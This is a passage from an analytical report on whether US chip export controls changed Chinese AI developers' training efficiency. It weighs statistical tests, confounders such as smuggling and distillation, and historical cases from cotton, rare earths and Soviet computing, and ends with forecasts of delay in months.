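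With 20 models on each side of a comparison, the standard error of the difference is 0.63 × √(2/20), or 0.20. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the 5% significance level, the shift must be at least 2.8 standard errors. That is 0.56 in log10 units, or a 3.6-fold change. The test would miss smaller shifts more than 20% of the time.

A difference-in-differences test has four groups, and each adds its own noise. With 20 models in each, the smallest shift that the test finds 80% of the time rises to 6.1-fold. These are the approximate numbers of models needed for smaller and larger shifts:

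| True shift in efficiency | Models on each side of a simple comparison | Models in each of four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 7 | 13 |
| 3-fold | 28 | 55 |
| 2-fold | 69 | 138 |
| 1.5-fold | 201 | 401 |

The row for a twofold shift is probably the most relevant. A restriction that cut compute tenfold would halve method efficiency if the elasticity e were +0.31 and double it if e were −0.3. With 20 models in each of four groups, the test would detect a doubling only 19% of the time. An estimate would have to be at least 3.6-fold to reach significance, so a significant result would greatly exaggerate a true twofold effect.

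All of this assumes that compute is known exactly, that β is correct and that the models' errors are independent. But the errors are not independent, because many models in the Mertens dataset are fine-tuned versions of the same original, and 770 of them come from only 211 base models. Models from one developer also share datasets and staff, and these change over time. If each side had four developers with five models each, and errors for models from the same developer had a correlation of 0.3, the simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift only if the shift were about 6.7-fold or larger.

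Changing the benchmark would not necessarily help. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles is 186-fold. A test with twenty models on each side could reliably detect only a shift of 6-fold or more.

### What else could look like a break

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the October controls. Its release gave developers everywhere a reason to spend more on language models, so a change in trend around the end of 2022 has at least two possible causes. Using a comparison group removes the effect of ChatGPT only if ChatGPT influenced both groups in the same way, which is doubtful if only one group could buy any chip it wanted.

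Stockpiles delay the effect of the controls. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* describes large Chinese stocks of A100, A800 and H800 chips from 2022 and 2023. A test for a break at the date of a rule may therefore find none, because developers have not yet run short of chips.

Some of China's chips do not appear in official records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (each with the computing power of one H100) by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000, about a quarter of what China obtained through legal purchases and its own production. Trade figures also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from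 Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

These figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal and domestic sources. Counting only those would understate the total by a factor of 1.2 to 2.3, with a median of about 1.6. The same error in estimates of training compute would appear in τ as an efficiency gain of that size. This is a risk for models whose training compute researchers infer from a company's hardware, but usually not for open models, because researchers can calculate their compute from parameters and tokens.

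Chips rented abroad add to the uncertainty. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports a tally of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including rented and smuggled chips. Its own estimate, based on the work that Chinese AI systems do, is 2.8 million. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the author calls the second method less precise and already knew the first result.

Records of large computing clusters don't solve the problem either. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimate that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They think Chinese owners may have become more secretive, although this has not reduced the dataset's coverage.

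Greater secrecy could also distort the slope. Random errors in measured compute flatten a regression line, because some models that look large are actually small, and vice versa. If such errors were typically twofold and compute varied as much among Chinese models as in the whole Mertens sample, the measured slope would be about 9% too low. If these errors appeared only after the controls and only for Chinese developers, φ would be about −0.07 even if the link between compute and capability had not changed.

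Errors in counting parameters can be much larger. The Mertens data list DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches the 6ND shortcut with all 671 billion parameters instead of the 37 billion active for each token. V3 therefore looks about 18 times less efficient than it was. If affected developers switched to mixture-of-experts models sooner than others, this mistake could hide a real gain in their efficiency.

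Epoch AI inferred the training compute of 11 important models in its trend data, including GPT-4o, from their benchmark scores. These estimates made no noticeable difference to its growth rates. Using them to test capability at equal compute would be circular, because they already assume the relation between compute and capability that the test is meant to check.

Gains from distillation can look like gains from compute scarcity. If Chinese developers began learning from stronger American models after the controls, and this cut the compute they needed to a third, τ would be about +0.38. Because that gain would depend on access to those models, a forecaster should not treat it as a lasting improvement in methods.

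Developers also choose which models and scores to publish. The leaderboard behind most of the Mertens data includes many fine-tuned versions of popular models, and comparing the original models by their best versions favours the one with more versions. Jin and colleagues found 207 follow-ups to a Chinese model with 3 billion parameters and 55 to a similar American one. If efficiency varied among follow-ups as much as it does among major developers' models, the best of 207 would look about twice as efficient as the best of 55, even if the two originals were equally good. In a pair of somewhat larger models, the American one had more follow-ups, so the bias would favour it instead.

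The log-odds scale magnifies small score differences near a benchmark's ceiling. Going from 97% to 98% corresponds to a 3.4-fold increase in compute, compared with a 1.12-fold increase for going from 50% to 51%. A few wrongly marked questions could therefore look like a large shift in efficiency, which is another reason to drop benchmarks near their ceiling.

Finally, the comparison group is not isolated from the restricted one. Chinese developers publish many of their models and methods, and Jin and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers mention Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. Suppose scarcity leads Chinese developers to a method that doubles their efficiency, and American developers adopt enough of it to gain 1.5-fold. The test would show a gain of only 1.33-fold. If American developers adopted all of it, the test would show no gain, even though scarcity had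 made models in both countries more efficient.

### Experience from monetary policy

Economists have had the same difficulty testing Lucas's argument. Estimates of how the US Federal Reserve sets interest rates changed markedly between the 1970s and later decades. Lucas's argument implies that simple models fitted to past data should have stopped working, yet many passed stability tests.

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, explained this with simulated economies. In most of them, people anticipate policy, so the coefficients of a simple model change when policy does. He generated 120 quarters of data under one interest-rate rule and 120 under another, then ran a Chow test at the known date of the change. He did this 5,000 times for each combination of economy and rules. In the median combination, the test detected a break in only 6% of samples,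 compared with the 5% expected by chance. The highest rate was 15.8%. Even when he made spending about twice as sensitive to interest rates, the rate stayed below 50%.

Rudebusch concluded that the tests failed to find a break because the coefficients changed only a little, not because the tests were weak. Simple models estimated under different policies also gave similar predictions, so missing the break did little harm. This is less reassuring for AI, because AI models differ so much that a test can easily miss a doubling or halving of efficiency, which would matter a great deal to a forecast.

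A test can also miss a known change. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve changed how it conducted monetary policy. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, fitted an equation for the Fed's interest-rate decisions to data from before the change and found that its typical error more than doubled afterwards. They tested two versions of the equation. A test of how well an equation fitted before a given date predicts later data gave p-values of 0.08 and 0.05. Another standard test gave 0.26 and 0.20, and searches for a break at an unknown date found no significant one.

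A test can also find a break where there was none. In simulations by Estrella and Fuhrer, a test similar to Chow's rejected stability 17% of the time when it should have done so only 5% of the time. The simulations used 100 observations, with each value depending on earlier ones. Successive models from one developer depend on each other in much the same way.

Many economists responded to Lucas by deriving their equations from theories of how households and firms make decisions, hoping that the parameters would stay the same when policy changed. Estrella and Fuhrer found that some of these models were less stable than simple ones fitted to past data, and Rudebusch cites two more theory-based models that failed stability tests. If a theory misdescribes people's aims or how they form expectations, its parameters shift when policy does. Theories of scaling exponents, or of how compute drives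 research, need testing for the same reason.

Estrella and Fuhrer also stress that a model that survives the policy changes in its sample may still fail under a new one. A link between compute and capability that held while Chinese developers could buy H800s might not hold under the much tighter remote access rule of November 2026. The delays reported that month were to release dates, so they can't show whether the link still holds.

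### Getting more from a small number of models

The most effective improvement would be to reduce variation among models from causes other than the controls. Researchers could train models with published recipes from before and after the controls, using the same text and the same levels of compute, and give them the same tests. If this cut the standard deviation from 0.63 to 0.1, five recipes on each side would be enough to detect a roughly 1.6-fold shift 80% of the time.

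Such an experiment would exclude gains from private data and distillation, which helps if the aim is to isolate better methods. Researchers should run each recipe at several sizes to see whether its advantage grows with scale.

For released models, researchers should fix the date, the delay and the list of affected developers before looking at the scores. They should also run the same test at a false date, such as October 2021. A "break" there would suggest that the two groups were already diverging, as they were in compute. They should report the full range of shifts consistent with the data. An estimate of no change would give a forecaster a very good reason to leave method efficiency fixed if the range were 20% either way, but very little reason if it ran from a fourfold loss to a fourfold gain.

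## What happened when other inputs were restricted

US controls on AI chips are only four years old, and a doubling or halving of method efficiency could easily go unnoticed in the available data. Restrictions on cotton, rare earth metals and computers have longer records. There, the equivalent of method efficiency is output per unit of the restricted input, such as the yarn a mill gets from each kilogram of cotton. Few studies measure this directly, so most of the evidence concerns patents, research spending and sales.

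### Cotton in the American Civil War

In 1860 British mills got 77% of their raw cotton from the southern United States and 17% from India. War broke out in April 1861, and the Union navy's blockade made southern cotton scarce and expensive. British cotton textile output fell by as much as half. The mills turned to Indian cotton, which was of lower quality and harder to clean and prepare for spinning.

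Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, tested whether inventors responded by comparing patents for the machines that mattered most for Indian cotton with patents for all other spinning technologies. The machines that mattered most were gins, which remove the seeds, and machines that loosen and clean the fibres. Their patents rose sharply compared with the rest. One large manufacturer, Dobson & Barlow, went through four gin designs in four years.

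The new machines also worked. Hanlon estimates that the waste from spinning Indian cotton fell by 19–30% between 1862 and 1868. Assuming a quarter of the cotton had been wasted before, each kilogram would have yielded 6–10% more yarn. That gain is useful but small compared with the loss of up to half the industry's output.

Cotton prices are further evidence. Indian cotton became much more plentiful relative to American cotton, so its relative price fell at first. But its relative price recovered from late 1862 and stayed at or above the pre-war level until 1874, because mills with suitable machines wanted more of it. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but their relative prices stayed low. Each country had supplied only about 3% of Britain's cotton, and people in the trade thought these varieties too minor to justify new machines.

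### Rare earths after 2010

Rare earths are 17 chemically similar metals used in magnets, catalysts, lasers and many other products, often in tiny amounts. In 2010, when China mined almost all of the world's supply, it tightened its export restrictions after a territorial dispute with Japan. World prices rose 10- to 45-fold and stayed high for about five years, until China lost a case at the World Trade Organization and relaxed the restrictions.

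Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, compared industries that depended heavily on rare earths with less dependent ones in the same countries, before and after 2010. They measured dependence by combining how much of each metal an industry needs with how hard that metal is to replace. Outside China, the more dependent industries patented more ways to use less of these metals or do without them.

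For each standard deviation of dependence, these industries' exports also grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster in 2010–2018 than they otherwise would have, or about 3% over eight years. Exports from dependent industries inside China, which still had plenty of rare earths, showed no such increase in growth. *When supply shocks to essential inputs spur innovation*, the team's summary for a general audience, reports that productivity in Japan grew 0.5 points a year faster for each standard deviation of dependence.

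In Alfaro and colleagues' economic model, invention cancels almost all of the losses that the restrictions cause outside China, but does not turn them into gains. Without new technology, the restrictions would have caused large losses abroad and a boom in China. The model fits the data best if more invention in one area means less in others, perhaps because the number of researchers is limited.

### Why inventors took different directions

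British inventors improved the use of Indian cotton, which had become relatively plentiful, while inventors after 2010 economised on rare earths, which had become scarce. A theory developed by the economist Daron Acemoglu can explain both. An invention that improves the use of an input is worth more if firms use a lot of that input, and if the input's price makes the goods produced with it expensive. The reward therefore depends on total spending on the input (price times quantity).

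Let q be the supply of the restricted input relative to the alternative. With technology unchanged, its relative price varies as q^(−1/σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution that Whitfill and Wu estimated for compute and researchers. Relative spending then varies as q^(1−1/σ). These are the effects of a tenfold fall in q:

| σ | Relative price of the scarce input | Relative spending on it | More rewarding invention |
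|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | Rises 100-fold | Rises 10-fold | Better use of the scarce input |
| 1 | Rises 10-fold | Unchanged | Neither |
| 2 (substitutes) | Rises 3.2-fold | Falls to about a third | Better use of the plentiful input |

Indian and American cotton were substitutes. Hanlon cites an earlier estimate of 1.96 for the elasticity of substitution (σ), and his own imprecise estimates are above 5.5. Rare earths and labour are complements in many industries, where Alfaro and colleagues find values of σ well below 1. The theory fits both episodes, although the cotton estimates are too rough to test it closely.

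How well the cotton case applies to AI depends on which inputs a forecaster compares. One kind of chip can often replace another, so the case is a reasonable guide to what happens when developers lose their preferred chips but can still get others. DeepSeek's software for the H800 resembles the new machines for Indian cotton. If the parallel holds, Chinese engineers will put most of their effort into whichever chips are most widely available, probably Huawei's, and neglect less common ones.

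Compute as a whole is harder to replace. Estimates of σ between compute and researchers range from about zero to 2.58, so it's unclear from the theory whether a general shortage would lead to methods that save compute or to methods that rely more on researchers. A low σ gives developers the strongest reason to save compute, but the shortage also does the most damage until they find ways to do so.

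### The 2007 rule on exports to China

In 2007 the United States began to require licences for certain exports to China if the seller knew, or should have known, that they were for military use. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped 18 of them after public comments. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) follows Chinese firms that had imported controlled products before 2007 and compares them with firms that had imported only products in the dropped categories.

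| Outcome | Change for importers of controlled products, relative to the comparison firms |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled products from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled products from all countries | −55.4% |
| R&D spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Sales | −3.4% |
| Capital | −5.7% |

Firms could replace only part of what they had bought from America. They patented more in both the controlled technologies and unrelated ones, so they did more than copy the missing products. Private firms accounted for most of the response.

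Chinese suppliers of the controlled products responded too, increasing their patent applications in the controlled technologies by 361%, but from a very low level. The increase was 0.07 applications per firm per year, which implies a rise from about one application a year for every 50 firms to one for every 11. Liu and colleagues had to identify suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, so some of these firms may have become suppliers only because of the rule, which would exaggerate its effect on existing suppliers.

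The Bureau chose the 18 dropped categories by considering each product's military use, the size of American exports and whether buyers could get the product elsewhere, so the firms that imported these products may have differed from other firms in other ways. When Liu and colleagues matched firms more closely, the rise in patents remained but the rise in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. Another method, which needed complete records for every firm, gave estimates of similar size, but several were not statistically significant.

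The larger problem for a forecaster is that R&D spending and patents measure effort and invention, not efficiency. The affected firms spent about 50% more on research and sold slightly less. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the new inventions eventually made firms more productive.

### Conflicting results for firms on the Entity List

The Entity List, another American export control, names firms instead of products. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed firm American technology, and the official policy for most Chinese firms is to presume denial. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), compared Chinese firms on the list with unlisted ones in the same sector that had similar patent histories. Listing reduced patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when adjusted for quality based on how often later patents cited each one.

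The losses came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Firms without such partners did not file fewer patents, and by one measure filed more. Firms with the strongest patent records also lost less. Unlisted Chinese firms filed slightly more patents if their fields supply technology to the targeted fields, and fewer if their fields build on the targeted technology.

Other studies report the opposite effect. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* finds that, among companies on China's stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022, being placed on the Entity List increased both patent applications and R&D, mainly where competition was intense and production costs were high. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* finds that listing raised manufacturers' R&D intensity by 16.58% in the following year, partly through government subsidies. But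 *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) finds no increase in R&D spending or intensity between 2015 and 2022.

Some of this conflict may come from the choice of measure. R&D intensity is usually research spending divided by revenue, and Albertson and colleagues estimate that listing reduces a firm's revenue by 58%. A firm whose revenue fell that much while its R&D intensity rose by 16.58% would have cut its research spending by about half. The two studies cover different firms, so this calculation shows only that R&D intensity can rise while research spending falls.

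Firms may also spend more on research after a restriction without necessarily making better products, because they have to develop parts they used to buy. Chen, in *US sanctions boost China’s R&D investment and output in some hi-tech fields*, reports on a Chinese study of nearly 1,000 companies, which found that sanctions had raised R&D investment in the affected sectors by 52.9% but had also made innovation significantly more expensive.

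Timing may explain more of the disagreement, but not all of it. In *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, Yu, Wang and Zhang found that listing at first hurt innovation, because firms got worse imports, lost foreign business and had less money for research. Over a longer period, it pushed them to do more of their own research. But Cao and colleagues found that the loss of high-technology patents grew after two years.

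Another difference between the policies is that the 2007 rule restricted particular products, while listing also reduced firms' work with American inventors. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that losing these partners caused much of the harm. For AI, this is a reason to expect a control on chips alone to harm method efficiency less than a policy that also cuts developers off from foreign research and models.

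### Soviet computers

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies limited sales of computers and other strategic goods to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. According to Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, the Soviet Union had built working electronic computers by the early 1950s, as had West Germany, France and Sweden.

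The Soviet Union never caught up with the United States in computing. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the US lead at from three years for internal memory to more than ten for high-performance magnetic storage. The agency expected the lead to grow. Soviet computers had improved, but Western and Japanese ones had improved faster.

Soviet engineers tried to adapt by building processors from several simple chips, because their factories had trouble making a whole processor on one chip. Western companies considered some of these designs too inefficient. The engineers also copied IBM's mainframes in a series called Ryad, but the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) reports that the Soviet Union and its allies made only 10–15% of the machines planned for 1971–75.

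Even importing a complete factory did not solve the problem. In 1976 a Japanese company handed over a plant in Yerevan that could make 120 million bits of computer memory a year, and stopped making that kind of memory itself the same year. In its first 18 months the plant produced fewer than 8 million bits, less than 5% of capacity, because Soviet metals were poor.

Skilled programming did not close the gap either. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, described Soviet bloc programmers as among the most inventive in the world, given the hardware they had. Yet a senior Soviet scientist admitted that even a fivefold increase in the electronics industry's capacity by 1995 would only keep the gap from widening.

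Low production made it harder for Soviet chip factories to improve, because a factory finds the steps that cause defects sooner when it makes more chips. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet production was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. The shortage of good computers also held back computer-aided design, which made it harder to develop better computers.

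Theft and smuggling did more to narrow the gap. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom, cites a US Defense Department calculation that Soviet acquisitions cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. But copying also kept Soviet engineers behind, because Western technology had usually advanced by the time they could reproduce it.

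It is unclear how much the export controls contributed to the failure. The CIA mainly blamed rigid planning, secrecy, production quotas and weak rewards for taking risks. In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all trying to get the same IBM computer. In 1978 the head of the Defense Department's control programme estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Nobody can check this estimate against a similar Soviet economy without controls. The domestic causes may not be entirely separate from the controls, since Cappiello (2010) argues in *Minding the Gap* that changes in Western controls led to changes in Soviet technology policy.

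### Conditions that favour adaptation

The cases differ in how soon people responded and how long the effects lasted. Only the cotton study measures something close to output per unit of the affected input.

| Case | Evidence on efficiency | Delay | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | Less waste from Indian cotton | Simple improvements within a year, a peak in patents after three | Patents stayed high for one to two years after the war |
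| Rare earths | Faster productivity growth in dependent industries | Companies announced plans to use less in 2010 | Exports grew faster through 2018, three years after China relaxed its limits |
| 2007 rule on exports to China | None | R&D rose within two years | Firms were still more likely to patent six years later |
| Entity List | None | Short-term losses, with disagreement about later years | Unsettled |
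| Soviet computers | None | Soviet copies of American microprocessors came four to seven years after the originals | The gap remained |

Adapting to a restriction is much easier when there is a usable alternative. British mills had Indian cotton, and their inventors only had to work out how to clean and prepare it. Soviet computer makers had no comparable substitute for Western production equipment.

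The alternative also needs a market large enough to repay the cost of invention. In one study, this condition distinguishes Indian cotton from Brazilian and Egyptian cotton. A small market also hurt Soviet manufacturers. *Soviet Union*, a Time magazine article from the 1970s, reports 300,000 computers in the United States and about 22,000 in the Soviet Union. China's market is much bigger than the Soviet Union's was, and Chinese technology companies also sell abroad.

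Smuggling or renting chips softens the effect of a restriction immediately, but a developer that can get enough chips this way has less reason to redesign its methods.

Access to foreign knowledge may matter as much as access to goods. Galeev and Sastry point out that the Soviet Union could recruit few foreign specialists, whereas China has hired engineers from leading chip companies and graduates of universities around the world. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that Chinese firms are also much better than Soviet firms were at using imported technology and building on it. In both respects, Chinese AI developers are better placed than Soviet computer makers were.

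Famous successes probably make adaptation look more common than it is. A burst of patents attracts historians and economists, while an industry that shrinks leaves them less to study. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that a blockade of France during the Napoleonic Wars sped up mechanised cotton spinning, but they also cite a study in which sanctions reduced output and real incomes in North Korea.

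Data on firms can have the same bias. Albertson and colleagues found no significant effect of listing on firms' solvency, but they could study only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese firms on the list. Their sample required at least three years of accounts after listing, which excluded firms that quickly went out of business.

### Where the comparison with compute fails

Alfaro and colleagues see a parallel between rare earths and AI chips, and cite Nvidia executives who say that US controls have strengthened Chinese innovation. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, so its executives' opinion is weak evidence. The two cases also differ in several ways.

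AI researchers need compute for their experiments, whereas inventors did not need American cotton to design a better gin. The Soviet case is the most similar to a restriction on AI compute, because a lack of good computers made it harder to design new ones.

Many products contain only tiny amounts of rare earths, so manufacturers could often pay much higher prices while they looked for alternatives. Compute, by contrast, is one of an AI developer's largest expenses, so a tenfold increase in its price would force most developers to cut back at once.

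Manufacturers also need only a limited amount of rare earths, so a carmaker that designs a motor without them has solved its problem. But an AI developer that learns to train the same model with half the compute can use the other half to train a better one, and so can any competitor that copies the method. Better methods let a restricted developer do more, but the missing chips still matter.

The restrictions also differed in whom they affected. China's limits affected manufacturers in Japan, Europe and America together, so many of the world's leading companies looked for solutions to the same problem. Chip controls restrict Chinese developers while their foreign rivals keep adding compute. British mills could count a return to pre-war output as a recovery, but a Chinese AI developer that returned to its old rate of progress would still be behind those rivals.

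These differences make it risky to apply historical numbers to AI, but the cotton case gives a sense of scale. If the supply of cotton halved and yarn per kilogram rose by 6–10%, the elasticity e, which relates method efficiency to compute, would be between about −0.09 and −0.14. With the same elasticity, a tenfold cut in compute would make AI methods only 1.2 to 1.4 times as efficient as they would be without the cut. The estimate depends on the assumed waste and ignores other improvements in spinning, and AI methods may have much more room to improve. Even so, cotton is one of the best-documented successes, and it offers little support for a forecast that scarcity would lead to enough efficiency gains to offset most of a tenfold cut.

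## Forecasting the effect of a tenfold cut in compute

Suppose a developer's next model would have scored 70% on a test like MMLU-Pro, after adjusting for guessing, but a restriction cuts the developer's compute to a tenth. The inputs below are illustrative, although two come from published estimates.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Score without the restriction | 70% | Invented |
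| Cut in compute | 10-fold | Invented |
| Change in log-odds per tenfold change in compute | 0.79 | The regression by Mertens and colleagues |
| Saving from distillation | 3-fold | Epoch AI's "several-fold" |
| Gain from better utilisation | 1.3-fold | Invented, for example a rise from 35% to 45% |

The log-odds of 70% are ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Subtracting 0.79 leaves 0.06, which corresponds to a score of 51%. This is the fixed-coefficient forecast, which assumes that the developer stays on its old curve and changes only the amount of compute.

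If the developer starts learning from a stronger model and also raises utilisation, the two gains multiply to 3.9. The shortfall in effective compute is 10/3.9, or about 2.6-fold. Its base-10 logarithm is 0.41, so the log-odds fall by 0.79 × 0.41, or 0.32, and the score falls to 63%.

| Response to the cut | Shortfall in effective compute | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10-fold | 51% |
| Starts distilling and raises utilisation | 2.6-fold | 63% |
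| Raises utilisation but has no access to a teacher | 7.7-fold | 54% |
| Raises utilisation but loses a teacher it was already using | 23-fold | 44% |

The last row may fit some Chinese developers best. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude, which it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). If the suspicion is right, these companies already had a teacher model before the latest chip rule, and losing it would remove a gain included in their current scores.

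The slope is also uncertain. Across its 95% interval, the score ranges from 42% to 61% without adaptation and from 59% to 66% with both gains.

### Why the gains do not simply multiply

Multiplying 3 by 1.3 assumes that neither gain reduces the other. But a developer that runs the teacher itself must do so on some of its remaining chips. If running the teacher takes a quarter of those chips' time, the combined gain falls from 3.9 to 2.9 and the score from 63% to about 60%.

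The gains from distillation and better utilisation may also overlap, as the separately measured gains did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. If they overlapped to the same degree on a logarithmic scale, 3.9 would shrink to 2.5 and the score would be 59%. That is probably too pessimistic, because distillation and utilisation act on different links.

The forecast needs a separate correction for any method that works best at large scale. Suppose the developer also copies a rival's architecture, which halves the compute needed for a training run of the size the developer could carry out before the cut.

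| How the saving depends on compute | Saving after the tenfold cut | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same at every scale | 2-fold | 68% |
| Grows as C^0.1 | 1.6-fold | 66% |
| Grows as C^0.39, like the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM | None (the new method needs more compute than the old one) | 63%, if the developer keeps its old method |

This correction applies only to methods the developer adopts after the cut, because the observed slope already reflects how the methods used before the cut depend on scale.

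### Converting the shortfall into months

A shortfall becomes a delay when the forecaster divides it by the speed at which effective compute would have grown:

delay in months = 12 × ln(shortfall) / ln(G)

G, the yearly growth factor of effective compute, is the growth factor of training compute multiplied by that of method efficiency. For training compute, Epoch AI recommends a factor of 4 to 5, based on models released up to May 2024. Its estimate for the period after February 2022 is 4.4 (90% interval 1.5 to 11.8). For method efficiency, Whitfill and colleagues estimate a factor of 3.5 from the growth of time horizons (95% interval 1.9 to 37).

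| Assumed yearly growth | G | Delay from a 2.6-fold shortfall | From 7.7-fold | From 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 4.5-fold, methods unchanged | 4.5 | 7.5 months | 16 months | 18 months |
| Compute 3-fold, methods 2-fold | 6 | 6.3 months | 14 months | 15 months |
| Compute 4.5-fold, methods 3.5-fold | 15.8 | 4.1 months | 8.9 months | 10 months |
| Compute 5-fold, methods 6-fold | 30 | 3.3 months | 7.2 months | 8.1 months |

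The same 2.6-fold shortfall therefore means a delay of anywhere from about three to eight months. The delay is shorter when progress is faster, because each month of progress is equivalent to a larger increase in compute. The number of months alone doesn't show this, so forecasters should also record the shortfall and the growth rate.

The formula gives a constant delay, which is right if compute is cut once and then grows as quickly as before. If growth also slows, the delay lengthens. For example, if compute grows 2.9-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold, the shortfall widens 1.55-fold each year, which adds about two months of delay a year at the third row's growth rate.

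Whitfill and colleagues modeled how large this effect could become, using OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. In their model, agents reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and they reach an 80% rate seven years late. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows. The dates depend on a time horizon that doubles every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025, so they are less useful than the pattern of longer delays for harder milestones. The model also assumes that AI systems cannot speed up research without more compute.

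### A cap on training runs or a limit on chip links

If a cap makes the largest permitted run ten times smaller, the fixed-coefficient forecast is again 51%. Better utilisation does not help, because the cap limits operations and a more efficient cluster only finishes the run sooner. If distillation reduces the compute needed threefold, the shortfall is 3.3-fold and the forecast score is 61%. The developer still has all its chips, so it can also let the model reason for longer. At MIRI's conversion rate, using about four times as many tokens per question would make up the remaining shortfall on tasks where longer reasoning helps.

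A fixed cap on training compute becomes more restrictive over time. If compute would otherwise have grown 4.5-fold a year, the 3.3-fold shortfall becomes 15-fold after one year.

A limit on chip links would reduce training compute by lowering utilisation. If slower links cut utilisation from 40% to 30%, the developer would lose a quarter of its training compute, and its score would fall only to 68%. For a tenfold loss, utilisation would have to drop to 4%, which could happen if the developer had to train across distant sites using ordinary software. Engineers could then recover much of the lost compute by making the sites exchange data less often. If they brought utilisation back to 30%, the score would again be 68%, compared with 63% for the developer that lost nine tenths of its chips and adapted. This assumes that the new software does not raise the model's loss, which researchers have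 not yet tested on the largest models. Experiments that fit inside one server would continue almost as before, so method efficiency should suffer less than under a cut in chips.

### The first months and the years after

A chip restriction may have no visible effect for the first few months, because developers release models they have already trained and some have stocks of chips. The 63% forecast applies to the first model the developer trains entirely after the cut, when its methods are still mostly the same as before.

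After that, the effect on research starts to matter. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, method efficiency moves towards a new path that depends on the compute available for experiments, and it covers half the distance within months as long as compute keeps growing quickly. The elasticity e sets how far the new path lies from the old one. The table shows the effect of the tenfold cut for several values of e, with the 2.6-fold shortfall as the starting point and a G of 15.8.

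| Elasticity e | Efficiency compared with no restriction | Total shortfall | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 (staff fixed, compute has the larger weight in research) | 4 times lower | 10-fold | 10 months |
| +0.31 (staff fixed, compute has a weight of one third) | 2 times lower | 5.2-fold | 7 months |
| 0 (the developer can copy its methods) | Unchanged | 2.6-fold | 4 months |
| −0.1 (like British cotton mills) | 1.3 times higher | 2.0-fold | 3 months |
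| −0.3 (strong adaptation) | 2 times higher | 1.3-fold | 1 month |

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American company's 3.5-fold advantage in compute over a Chinese one may make its research about 1.9 times faster at equal capability. If the same relation held for a tenfold cut, research would run at 31% of its old speed. Methods that would have become 3.5 times as efficient in a year would become only 1.5 times as efficient, putting the developer 2.4-fold behind where it would have been without the cut. This rough check gives a result between the first two rows, but it leaves out copying, which would reduce the loss.

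Four to seven months is a reasonable forecast for the first year or so, if the developer can start distilling and effective compute grows about as fast as the central estimate. Over several years, both the sign of e and the growth rate are uncertain, so a single number would be misleading.

### When the old coefficients are still usable

Economists who advise central banks must also choose between trusting an old model and allowing for changed behaviour. *Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) divides the effect of a policy into two parts. The direct effect is what happens if people believe that the usual policy regime continues. The expectations-formation effect is the further change when they conclude that the regime has changed and revise their decisions, which is the problem Lucas described. A model fitted to past data can reliably forecast the effects of a modest intervention,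 meaning one too ordinary to change people's beliefs about the regime.

Leeper and Zha judge this by dividing the direct effect by the standard deviation of such effects in the past. A result near 2 is a warning. In their model of the American economy, many of the interest-rate changes that the Federal Reserve routinely considers pass this test, and some of them still have sizeable effects.

They also found that a small but persistent intervention is more likely to make a fitted model fail than a large but brief one. One reason is how surprises add up over time. If each year's surprise is independent and has equal weight, the sum over four years has a standard deviation √4, or 2, times that of a single year. A surprise of three standard deviations in one year therefore moves the sum by 3/2, or 1.5, of its own standard deviations, while a surprise of one standard deviation in each of the four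 years moves it by 4/2, or 2.

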